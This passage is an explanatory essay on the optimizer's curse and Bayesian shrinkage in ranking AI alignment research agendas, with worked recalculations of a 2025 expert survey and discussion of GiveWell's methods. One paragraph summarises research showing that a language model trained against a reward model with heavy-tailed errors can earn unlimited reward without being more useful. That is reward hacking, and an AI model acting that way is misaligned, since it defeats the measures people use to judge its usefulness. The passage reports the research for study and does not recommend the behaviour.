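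The same two factors, 0.8 and 0.2, apply in titotal's simulation of charities, where the speculative interventions were four times as noisy as the grounded ones and ranked first 93% of the time. After titotal applied the correction, a grounded intervention ranked first 90% of the time. The funder then picked the better of the top grounded and top speculative interventions about 75% of the time. This funder also saved more lives on average than one who ignored speculative interventions, because it could still choose a speculative intervention when the estimate was high enough.

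The formula for the gain explains why ignoring the speculative half had done so well. With 15 interventions of each kind and a true spread of 100 lives per million dollars, the best-looking grounded one saves about 155 lives on average and the best-looking speculative one about 78. The two groups were equally good, but the funder could more easily tell good interventions from bad ones in the grounded group.

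B depends on the ratio of σ to τ, so large errors alone do not justify marking an agenda down heavily. Suppose speculative agendas also differ more from one another, so that τ is 120 for them instead of 30. Then B is 0.8 despite the noise of 60, the estimate of 190 falls only to 172, and the speculative agenda comes out ahead. People who favour long shots often believe something like this, that most speculative ideas achieve nothing and a few achieve an enormous amount. They may be right, but a belief about τ needs more evidence than a high estimate for one agenda.

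So far the funder has known which estimates are noisy. If it doesn't, a very high estimate can itself be a warning. Denrell and Liu showed that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, because performance that extreme occurs mainly where luck has the most influence. titotal's figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose half of the interventions are speculative, but the funder can't tell which. For each estimate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the intervention is speculative and its average true value:

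| Estimate (lives saved) | Chance it is speculative | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 340 | 94% | 80 |
| 500 | over 99% | 100 |

Interventions estimated at 340 have a lower average true value than those estimated at 225, because an estimate of 340 almost certainly comes from the noisy group, while one of 225 could plausibly belong to a good grounded intervention. The average rises again for estimates above about 340, but it doesn't match the average at 225 until the estimate reaches about 420.

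Early success that breeds more success can have a similar effect. *A normative theory of luck*, a later review of Denrell and Liu's work, explains that the most successful people or firms have probably worked in settings where success strongly reinforces itself and early luck can outweigh merit. An alignment agenda could benefit in the same way if one striking early paper attracted students and money, which led to more papers and then higher ratings. A funder that treated each of those papers as independent evidence would set σ too low and shrink the agenda's estimate too little.

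### Correcting the 2025 survey

The expert survey of research priorities is a good place to try the correction because the number of raters per sub-area ranged from three to sixteen. O'Brien and colleagues did not shrink their scores, so the figures below are new calculations from their published averages.

The 76 average importance ratings have a mean of 3.82, which can serve as m. Their variance is 0.435, but part of that is noise. If single ratings of the same sub-area have variance v, the average of n ratings has noise variance v/n, and across the 76 sub-areas 1/n averages 0.185. Therefore

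0.435 = τ² + 0.185v.

The few published values of v for importance range from 0.29 to 2.95. Using the same round value as before, v = 1, gives τ² = 0.25. For a sub-area with three raters, σ² is then 0.333 and B is 0.43. B rises to 0.69 with nine raters and 0.80 with sixteen.

| Sub-area | Raters | Published importance | Corrected, v = 1 | Corrected, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
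| Forecasting which abilities will emerge | 3 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.62 |
| Multi-agent security | 7 | 4.57 | 4.30 | 4.44 |
| Access control | 4 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| Detection of latent capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 3 | 4.67 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Loss landscape analysis | 3 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 2.60 |

With v = 1, oversight of AI agents moves ahead of the survey's top-ranked sub-area, forecasting which abilities will emerge. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers had the same published importance as oversight but end up well below it, because three people rated the tests and nine rated oversight. Loss landscape analysis gains a full point but remains last.

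The result depends on v. If v is 0.5, τ² rises to 0.34, the correction is milder, and forecasting still ranks above oversight, 4.62 to 4.55. The two switch ranks when v is about 0.68, a value that the published data neither confirm nor exclude.

Neither order deserves much confidence. There is about a 57% chance that a large panel would put oversight above forecasting if v = 1, and the same chance that it would put forecasting above oversight if v = 0.5.

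The survey ranked sub-areas by importance times tractability, so a complete correction has to shrink both. Average tractability ratings varied less, with a mean of 3.53 and a variance of 0.242, while 1/n averaged 0.190. If v is again 1, nearly four-fifths of that variance is noise and only 0.05 is real. Multiplying the corrected averages gives oversight of AI agents and detection of latent capabilities about 16.5 points each, while forecasting drops from first place, with 21.25, to third, with 15.8. Oversight still leads if v is 0.5, by 18.3 to 18.1, and forecasting stays first only if v is below about 0.4. The case for ranking oversight first is therefore stronger for the combined score than for importance alone.

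The normal model doesn't fit a five-point scale perfectly. Ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so a single value of v may pull the highest averages down too far. The correction also accounts only for chance in who answered. It estimates what a large panel of similar researchers would say, so if they share a mistaken view of a sub-area, the corrected score will contain the same mistake.

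### Taking the prior from the options themselves

The survey calculation estimated m and τ from the sub-areas' own ratings, a method called empirical Bayes. In this method, m is the average of all the estimates, and τ² is their variance minus the variance expected from noise. The funder then shrinks each estimate towards that average.

Ratings of weapons tests affect the score for debate because the full set of scores shows how much agendas usually differ. A funder needs to know that to judge whether one unusually high score is believable. If the scores are hardly more spread out than noise alone would make them, a high score is probably due to luck.

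Smith and Winkler also describe a compromise for a funder that has some idea of m but isn't sure of it. The funder states its best guess, m₀, and the variance of its uncertainty about that guess, τ₀². It then shrinks each estimate towards a blend of m₀ and the average estimate, with the average receiving the weight

τ₀²/(τ₀² + (τ² + σ²)/n)

when all n estimates are equally noisy. With many agendas the average dominates, and with few the funder's guess counts for more. In the case of ten agendas with τ = σ = 1, a funder whose uncertainty about m also has a standard deviation of 1 would give the average a weight of 0.83.

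Engineers are starting to use empirical Bayes on AI systems themselves. *SAGE* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions, tests several versions on live traffic and keeps the best one. Multiplying the winners' measured improvements together gave a total gain of 29.4%, which the paper describes as optimistically biased. It therefore shrinks each winner's result towards the average of all the versions tested before combining the results.

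The formula assumes that σ is known for every option, which is seldom true. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (2026) develops a method for when the noise differs between options and must be estimated. Such methods can drop the normal prior and use the observed distribution of the estimates instead. But they become unstable where observations are sparse, so the paper adds a safeguard for those regions. Observations are sparse around the highest estimate, which is the one that interests a funder.

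### Tests on online experiments

Companies that run online experiments can check these corrections, because they can repeat an experiment and see whether the first result holds up. Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new participants, with about 940 people or groups of people in each. They compared three predictions of the second result:

| Prediction | Average error (thousandths) |
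|---|---|
| First result taken at face value | 1.280 |
| First result after ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| First result after hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage, which uses the same τ for every experiment, reduced the error by 12%. Mudd and colleagues' hybrid version reduced it by 21%. The second results were noisy too, so even a perfect correction would have left some error.

Hybrid shrinkage goes easier on extreme results. It replaces τ² with a separate figure for each experiment,

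((V − m)² + τ²)/4,

which grows with the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. If m is 0 and τ and σ are both 1, ordinary shrinkage keeps half of every estimate. The hybrid keeps a third of an estimate of 1, 56% of an estimate of 2, and 96% of an estimate of 10. Mudd and colleagues found that ordinary shrinkage had pulled Meta's most successful changes too close to the average, because very large effects were more common than the normal curve allows. In their simulations, when large effects were common enough, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction at all.

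A funder of alignment research should be cautious about copying the hybrid method. Meta's results are averages over hundreds of participants, so their noise is roughly normal and seldom produces an extreme result by itself. An estimate of an agenda's promise, by contrast, can be far off because someone multiplied several guesses together or misunderstood the mechanism.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) examines noise with a long tail of this kind. In its model, a firm's skill is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its performance is skill plus luck. If luck follows the normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a performance of 2 implies an 82% chance of high skill, and a performance of 10 makes high skill all but certain. With the paper's long-tailed luck, the chances are 71% for a performance of 2 and only 55% for a performance of 10, because a 10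 is mostly luck at either skill level and the one-point difference in skill explains very little of it.

They then simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck was long-tailed and stayed with a firm for life, the share rose at first and then fell back to about half, so firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When each firm's luck was redrawn every period, selection worked even with the long tail. Similarly, when a funder narrows its list in several rounds, the extra rounds help if new people make new estimates, but if everyone reuses the original estimate, the later rounds mostly select for its errors.

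Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared a wider range of corrections and found that the best one depends on what the decision maker wants to know. They distinguish expected disappointment from regret, which is what the funder loses by not always choosing the best agenda. In the earlier example of three agendas worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment was 0.54 and the regret was 0.32. The difference, 0.22, is the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the best agenda's true value. Smith and Winkler's original disappointment figures, which they later corrected, match this difference, so their faulty simulation may have compared the winner's estimate with the best agenda's value instead of the winner's own.

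In simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, no method was best throughout. The uncorrected estimate did best when the true difference between the options was large, and a method called cross-fitting was best at removing disappointment when the options were similar. Choosing the option with the higher raw average was hard to improve on for minimising regret. This fits the theory, because both options had the same number of participants, so shrinkage would not have changed their order.

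Cross-fitting is easy to adapt to a panel of judges. The funder splits the panel in half, uses one half's ratings to choose an agenda and the other half's to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The half that estimates the agenda's value did not choose it, so its errors do not favour the winner, and the funder needs no prior. But each choice rests on only half the ratings, and the halves may choose different agendas. The method could work for a sub-area with sixteen raters, but hardly with three. It also fails if both halves make the same mistakes.

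In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues proposed the parametric bootstrap as another remedy, alongside a version of shrinkage. An analyst simulates the whole assessment many times with fresh noise, measures how far the simulated winners fall short of their estimates, and subtracts that amount from the real winner's estimate. Berman and colleagues found that methods of this kind often gave small errors when the options differed moderately, but that the results depended on settings for which theory offers little guidance.

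### Why agendas offer far less data

Meta runs thousands of experiments, can calculate the noise in each from its own data, and can repeat the ones it doubts. An alignment funder may compare ten agendas once, with a few ratings for each, and never learn the true value of any of them.

The shortage matters most when the funder estimates τ from its own list. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinking towards the group average undervalues an option that really is far better than the rest. To illustrate the first problem, suppose the ten agendas again have τ = σ = 1, and the funder knows σ but not τ. It estimates τ² by subtracting 1 from the variance of its ten estimates, and the correct answer is 1. About one time in eight the result is zero or negative, and the funder concludes that the agendas are all equally good. One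 time in ten the result is above 2.2, and the funder keeps at least 69% of each estimate's distance from the average when it should keep half. With only three agendas, the result is zero or negative 39% of the time.

Even with the survey's 76 sub-areas, the factor is fairly uncertain. If v is exactly 1, the estimate of 0.25 for τ² has a standard error of about 0.07, so the factor for a sub-area with three raters could easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.49. Not knowing v adds to that uncertainty. A funder with ten agendas faces much more uncertainty and has to base most of its beliefs about m and τ on information from outside its own list.

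## Choosing a prior when there is little evidence for one

Nobody has measured what any alignment agenda has achieved, so a funder cannot directly estimate the value of a typical agenda (m) or the spread around it (τ). Every indirect source of estimates is flawed.

### Where a prior could come from

Past alignment agendas would be the natural source for m, but the field is so young that few have run their course, and researchers still disagree about what those few achieved. People also remember the agendas that attracted money and students better than the ones that faded, so averaging over the remembered ones would make m too high.

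Other research fields have longer records, but someone has to decide which of them are similar enough to alignment research. Interpretability could be classed as a kind of neuroscience, a kind of software testing or a branch of machine learning, and each choice would give a different prior. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the same difficulty with charities in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The prior for a charity that treats children for parasitic worms could be based on the average worm charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and Karnofsky had no figures for any of them.

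The assumed spread matters as much as the comparison group. In a comment on the GiveWell post, David Barry started from a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed the charity was in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of ten at most, a typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical figure is about $4,500.

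The other agendas on the funder's list are the easiest source to use, but there are too few of them to estimate τ precisely, and their values are themselves only estimates. If advocates have inflated all of these estimates, m is too high as well. The choice of which agendas to list is also partly arbitrary, and adding ten weak ones would lower m and therefore the corrected value of every other agenda.

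Karnofsky's example of a prior taken from a list is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews to each, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97. It would score 4.67 with one imaginary review and 3.70 with 100. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number and that lowering the number had changed its rankings dramatically. The correction applied to the 2025 survey of research priorities likewise gave each sub-area four imaginary ratings at the average, because v/τ² was 1/0.25.

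A funder can rule out some priors by checking what they imply about the total value of all agendas. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025, enough for 40 agendas at $10 million each. Suppose that money lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point in total, or 10,000 micro-dooms, which is a generous guess. The average agenda would then be worth 250 micro-dooms, and if none did harm, at most four could be worth 2,500 or more. A prior that puts the average agenda at 5,000 would imply that the 40 agendas together lowered the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. This check depends on a guess about the total, and it constrains m much better than τ.

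### Estimates made by multiplying guesses

People often estimate a speculative agenda's promise by multiplying several guesses, such as the chance that a danger is real, the chance that the research would remove it, the chance that AI developers would use the result, and the share of the credit due to the extra money. If V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_k, then

log V = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log x_k.

On a logarithmic scale the errors add up, and the sum of several independent errors roughly follows the normal curve. On an ordinary scale, the error in the product grows with the product itself and can be enormous on the high side, which the usual formula does not allow for. The funder should therefore take logarithms, shrink, and convert back. With m now standing for the median agenda, the corrected value is

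m × (V/m)^B.

τ and σ are convenient to measure in powers of ten. Suppose the median agenda is worth 1 and τ is half a power of ten, so about two-thirds of agendas are worth between 0.3 and 3. An analyst multiplies four guesses and gets 1,000. Each guess has independent noise of half a power of ten. The variances add, so the noise in the product is √(4 × 0.5²), or one power of ten.

The shrinkage factor B is 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. The estimate of 1,000 is three powers of ten above the prior median, so the funder multiplies 3 by 0.2 to get 0.6, and the corrected median is 10^0.6, or about 4. There is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.5 and 30.

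The long upper end of that range pulls the mean up to 6.8. A funder trying to do the most good on average should compare means, and the mean for an unassessed agenda is 1.9 under this prior. So the estimate of 1,000 makes the agenda about three and a half times as attractive as an unassessed one, not hundreds of times.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed noise:

| Noise (powers of ten) | Factor B | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
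|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 251 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 32 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Doubling τ moves the median as much as halving the noise. Two funders who accept the same estimate of 1,000 can therefore arrive at medians that differ by a factor of 60, only because one puts the noise at a quarter of a power of ten and the other at a full power of ten.

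A logarithmic model can't represent an agenda that achieves nothing or does harm. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point in reply to Karnofsky, noting that some health programmes have negative effects and others save more money than they cost. He therefore regarded the logarithmic model as only a useful approximation. Alignment research could do harm by making AI systems more capable without making them safer. A funder could estimate the chances of failure and harm separately, and apply the logarithmic correction only to the size of the benefit if the agenda works.

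### A ranking of threats to humanity

The blogger titotal simulated people ranking threats such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war by their chance of causing human extinction. Each run drew 100 true probabilities from a power law, under which threats at least ten times as probable are a tenth as common. It then multiplied each probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two powers of ten to produce the estimates. The top-ranked threat typically had an estimated chance of about 1% and a true chance nearer one in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold.

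That figure depends almost entirely on the two assumed spreads. On a logarithmic scale, titotal's power law has a standard deviation of 0.43 powers of ten, while the errors have one of two powers of ten. The errors are therefore nearly five times as large as the real differences, and B is below 0.05. Reducing the errors' standard deviation to one power of ten shrank the overestimate by a factor of about 100. Someone who believed the real differences also had a standard deviation of two powers of ten would set B at one half and discount the top threat far less.

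titotal based the noise on how widely experts disagree about these risks, and the true spread on natural hazards and conflicts. The severity of earthquakes, floods and wars often follows a power law. But those laws compare large and small events of one kind, while the model needs the differences between kinds of threat. It is the problem of choosing a similar field again, and titotal concedes that nobody can check the answer, since humanity has never gone extinct.

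In another version, half the threats had noise of one power of ten and the other half had noise of two. The top threat in the noisier half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the better-understood half, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord has estimated that the extinction risk from AI is about 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal observes that someone who started from Ord's figures, but thought the one for AI was much noisier, could reasonably rank nuclear war first.

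### Karnofsky's case against literal expected values

An expected value is the average result of an action, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Karnofsky's 2011 post criticised donors who calculated expected values from rough guesses and gave to whatever scored highest. Such a donor might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, based on a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Karnofsky also thought the practice gave charities a reason to hide their results, because donors would rely on a theoretical estimate for that type of programme, and details could only lower the estimate.

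The extreme case is a stranger who threatens some gigantic harm unless you hand over a few dollars, a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose that actions have an average value of 0 and a spread of 1, and that someone claims a value of X for one action, with an error as large as X itself. The ordinary formula gives a corrected value of

X/(X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of a million about a millionth. A donor who merely allowed a 99.99% chance that the claim of a million was worthless would still value the action at 100. Karnofsky concluded that discounts which sound very cautious can be far too small.

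GiveWell's post suggests that the analysis extends to logarithms, but this particular result needs an extra assumption. If the noise is fixed at one power of ten, as in the worked case above, bigger claims always get bigger corrected values. A claim of a million becomes 16, and a claim of 10³⁰ becomes a million. To dismiss extravagant claims, a funder must also assume that they are noisier than modest ones, which is plausible because they usually rest on more guesses.

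Karnofsky did not want donors to use the formula routinely. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down, so a formal prior might be less accurate. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the comments that the correction was meant to show that raw estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculation was much harder.

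### Whether anyone can defend a prior

Chris Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected both the formula and Karnofsky's intuitive version of it in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic. Smith and Winkler's correction may work well for an organisation with long records of what it predicted and what happened, but donors comparing novel causes have no such records. Chris Smith argued that telling them to use a prior is a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has.

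Chris Smith also rejected the idea that people could make up for missing evidence with their own probabilities. Atheists might put the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 10%, 1% or 0.001%. All three answers mean "unlikely" in conversation, but the result of a calculation could change by a factor of 10,000 depending on which one is used. Smith first put the chance that scientists will copy a human brain into a computer within a lifetime at one in 10,000, then at one in 100, and settled on one in 1,000. A funder that treats such numbers like the odds of a coin toss will wrongly believe its method is reliable.

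This argument also counts against treating Karnofsky's gut feeling as a prior. If it were one, he could draw it as a curve and do the calculation, even if he could barely justify the curve. Chris Smith would call Karnofsky's approach ordinary critical thinking. Smith recommended doing more of it by looking at a problem through several models, learning more about the subject, and funding work that produces measurable results soon enough to show which models can be trusted.

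Refusing to state numbers doesn't remove the bias. A funder that ranks agendas by enthusiasm still makes errors, and it has probably overrated the agenda it likes best. Choosing the agenda that does well under the most models has the same flaw, because the number of models it does well under also depends partly on luck. More research and more models reduce noise, but they would help just as much with an agenda picked at random, and the funder still wouldn't know how much to lower its expectation of the agenda that came first.

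Leaving the estimates unadjusted also amounts to choosing a prior, one with unlimited spread, under which an agenda worth a billion times the typical one would not be unusual. In the worked case, even keeping 90% of the distance between an estimate and the typical value on the logarithmic scale would require agendas' true values to have a standard deviation of three powers of ten. An informal prior with a standard deviation of half a power of ten may be hard to defend, but it is easier to defend than one that wide.

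Chris Smith's objection still limits what the correction can guarantee. The proof that the winning agenda won't, on average, fall short of its corrected estimate holds only if the prior is right, and sensible people can hold priors that favour different agendas. So it is better to ask which priors would change the decision. Suppose an established agenda has an estimate of 10, with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 powers of ten, and a speculative one has an estimate of 1,000, with a noise standard deviation of one power of ten. If the median agenda is worth 1, the speculative agenda has the higher corrected mean whenever τ, the prior's standard deviation in powers of ten, is above 0.51.

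The funder then only has to decide whether more or fewer than about two-thirds of agendas are worth between a third and three times the median. If its advisers think nearly all are, it should choose the established agenda. If they expect hundredfold differences to be common, it should choose the speculative one. If they can't agree, the funder at least knows that its decision depends on a guess about τ, and that arguing further over whether the estimate should be 1,000 or 800 would be a waste of time.

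### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky described a less formal alternative in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions by how reliable each perspective seems. An unreliable perspective gets limited influence, however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

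One reason for the limit is that a single wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. If the true chance of one were 1 in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an equally unlikely eleventh, his estimate would be far too high. Karnofsky still valued sequence thinking for producing new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism. He thought the world needed more of it, and preferred cluster thinking mainly for the final choice between options.

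He also argued that successful forecasters work this way, combining several models without letting any one dominate. Their record supports averaging predictions, whereas cluster thinking averages decisions. Averaging predictions doesn't prevent one model from dominating a decision. Suppose that nine models value an agenda at 1 and a tenth values it at a million. If each model has a one in ten chance of being right, the expected value is about 100,000, almost all of it from the tenth model.

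If the ten figures are instead noisy readings of a single quantity, the funder should average their logarithms, which gives about 4. The case for limiting extreme arguments therefore depends on whether an extreme figure is more likely to be a mistake or a real possibility that the other models left out, and a funder has to judge that case by case. In GiveWell's companion page, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky tried to derive the limit formally and reported that combining models tends to cap the influence of highly uncertain ones. The success of forecasters supports the limit less strongly than such a derivation would, because nobody scores forecasters on how much good their decisions do.

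### What GiveWell does

GiveWell relies mostly on cost-effectiveness estimates to direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Noah Haber, one of the winners of its 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was favouring programmes whose noisy estimates had come out high. He wanted it to attach a range to every input, simulate the range of possible results, and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile, which the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding.

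Using a fixed percentile penalises noise, but it isn't shrinkage, so it reduces extreme estimates too little and typical ones too much. If a raw estimate has noise of one power of ten, the rule divides it by about seven, whatever its size. An estimate of 1,000 falls only to 144, whereas the correction in the worked case reduced it to 4. An estimate of 1 falls to 0.14, although it was already typical.

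In December 2023, GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it was already correcting the inputs and that a second penalty would count the same doubts twice. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, but GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13 because no other study has replicated it and the treatment had much smaller effects on things like years of schooling. The evidence is better for vitamin A supplements and seasonal malaria medicine, so GiveWell multiplies the measured effect of the supplements by 0.74 and uses the effect of the malaria medicine roughly as reported.

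GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its staff have a better sense of what is plausible for adult incomes than for a programme's overall cost-effectiveness. Adjusting inputs would be useful for alignment too. Nobody knows how many micro-dooms a typical agenda averts, but a funder could find out how often AI developers have adopted published safety techniques and shrink an advocate's guess about adoption towards that rate.

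If every adjusted input is right on average given the evidence, and the inputs are independent, their product is also right on average and the winner needs no further correction. But mistakes in the adjustments can bring the curse back, because a programme that GiveWell treats too leniently will rise in the ranking. GiveWell has found some such mistakes itself. Its model cut the benefit of mosquito nets for insecticide resistance by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, a difference it blamed mostly on noisy tests. GiveWell also admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments are accurate, because it never observes the true values. It adds that adjusting inputs doesn't help if the model leaves out something important.

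Another contest entrant, Rao, used an explicit prior in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* to shrink GiveWell's estimates for its top charities towards a common mean. New Incentives, which gives parents cash for vaccinating their children, fell from second place to fourth. It fell only to third when Rao included a quarter of the estimated noise, and stayed second with an eighth. So a funder that measures only the obvious sources of error may wrongly conclude that the correction makes no difference. Rao called the approach rough, doubted that a normal distribution suited either the prior or the estimates, and no longer endorses every argument in the post.

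GiveWell decided to publish ranges for its main inputs but to keep ranking programmes by its best guesses, while also considering expert opinion and track records. For a mosquito net programme in Uganda, an illustrative best guess was 18 times the value of giving cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 times and a 75th percentile of 27 times.

### Heavy tails in true values and in errors

All the calculations with m and τ so far rely on normal distributions, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The optimizer's curse can be almost harmless if the true values have heavy tails, and far worse if the errors do.

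If a few agendas are hundreds of times better than the rest, and errors seldom exceed a factor of three, the agenda with the highest estimate is almost certainly one of the exceptional ones. Its estimate may still be somewhat too high, but most of its apparent lead is real. People who think the optimizer's curse matters little in philanthropy usually have this case in mind.

If the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, an extremely high estimate is mostly error, just as extreme performance is mostly luck in Denrell, Liu and Le Mens's model of firms with long-tailed luck. Because the size of the error is unrelated to an agenda's true value, the agendas that pass a high enough threshold are on average no better than typical.

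The table compares two kinds of error with the same standard deviation, 1.73 times the spread of true values. The long-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Each figure is the average true value of the selected agendas, in standard deviations above m.

| Share of agendas selected | Normal errors | Long-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 11% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Top 4.5% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
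| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.67 | 0.31 |

Picking the top tenth works well in both cases. With long-tailed errors, though, stricter selection soon makes the result worse, and agendas in the top thousandth are barely better than ones picked at random. A funder in this position should use estimates to discard the weaker agendas, and treat an astonishing estimate as a reason to look for a mistake.

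Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which is a learned measure of what people prefer, while penalising it for drifting from the original model. If the reward model's errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

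Alignment agendas probably resemble the second case more than the first, at least after a funder has discarded the obviously weak ones. The remaining agendas tend to be closer in value, and their value is limited because no agenda can remove more risk than exists. Errors in estimating that value have no such limit, and an advocate who overlooks one necessary condition, as in Karnofsky's cryonics example, can overestimate an agenda by a factor of thousands.

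This argument is based on how people make estimates, and there is almost no data to test it. The 2025 survey and the TASTE study both used five-point scales, which cut off the extremes of both true values and errors. A funder could learn more by asking several people to estimate the same agendas in micro-dooms, separately and without an upper limit. If most of their answers fell within a factor of ten of each other but a few differed from the rest by a factor of 10,000, the errors would have heavy tails even on a logarithmic scale. The funder could not use this exercise to detect a mistake that everyone made, or to learn how much the agendas' true values differ.

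## Correcting for judgements that are not independent

Averaging four raters' scores halves the noise of a single score only if the raters' errors are independent. Raters who have read the same papers and trained under the same people will sometimes make the same mistake, which averaging does not remove. The harm depends on whether the mistake affects every agenda equally or only some of them.

### Errors that raise or lower every estimate

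Suppose a funder overestimates how readily AI developers adopt outside research, and this raises every agenda's estimate by the same amount. The error in agenda i's estimate is then c + eᵢ, where c is the same for every agenda and eᵢ is specific to agenda i. If each total error has variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and eᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

Adding c to every estimate cannot change which one is highest, so choosing the highest favours only agendas with a high eᵢ, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). With three equally good agendas and independent errors, Smith and Winkler found an expected disappointment of 0.85σ. With correlated errors it becomes

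0.85σ√(1 − ρ),

which is 0.71σ if ρ is 0.3 and 0.60σ if ρ is 0.5. The funder also chooses better. When neighbouring agendas differ by one σ, independent errors let it pick the best of three 73% of the time. A correlation of 0.75 halves the noise that affects the ranking, so the chance rises to 92%.

But c stays in the winner's estimate. It would average out over many unrelated decisions, but a funder that relies on the same mistaken assumption for ten years repeats the same error. If c averages b instead of zero, perhaps because every advocate exaggerates, the expected disappointment is b + 0.85σ√(1 − ρ). Shrinking the estimates towards the list's average doesn't remove c, because that average contains it too. The funder needs information from outside the list, especially if it is deciding whether to fund alignment research at all.

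Most mistakes affect some agendas more than others. A funder that wrongly expects very capable AI within two years will overrate work that finishes quickly and underrate theory that needs a decade. It can test for this by recalculating its estimates with several arrival dates and seeing whether a different agenda comes out on top.

A judge's general severity can also bias comparisons between agendas. If every judge rates every agenda, a harsh judge lowers all the averages equally. If judges rate only some agendas, as in the 2025 survey of research priorities, a harsh judge lowers only the averages of the agendas they rated. Subtracting each judge's own average rating corrects for this if the judges rated similar sets of agendas. Otherwise, it also removes real differences between the sets.

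### The effective number of judges

Now suppose several judges rate one agenda, each with an error of variance s², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs², so the result is

s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

Independent judges would give s²/n. Setting s²/n* equal to the correlated result shows how many independent judges would be as accurate as the actual panel:

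n* = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This is the effective number of judges. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Actual judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds on precision and value "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explained more intuitively why an extra expert whose opinions correlate with those of the existing experts usually adds very little, a result they also found surprising.

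Large panels therefore deserve less extra trust than the formula for independent raters implies. The average of sixteen independent ratings has less than a fifth of the noise variance of the average of three. If ρ is 0.3, it has about two-thirds. Reducing the correlation can help more than adding raters. Nine raters with ρ = 0.15 are equivalent to 4.1 independent raters, which a panel with ρ = 0.3 cannot match at any size.

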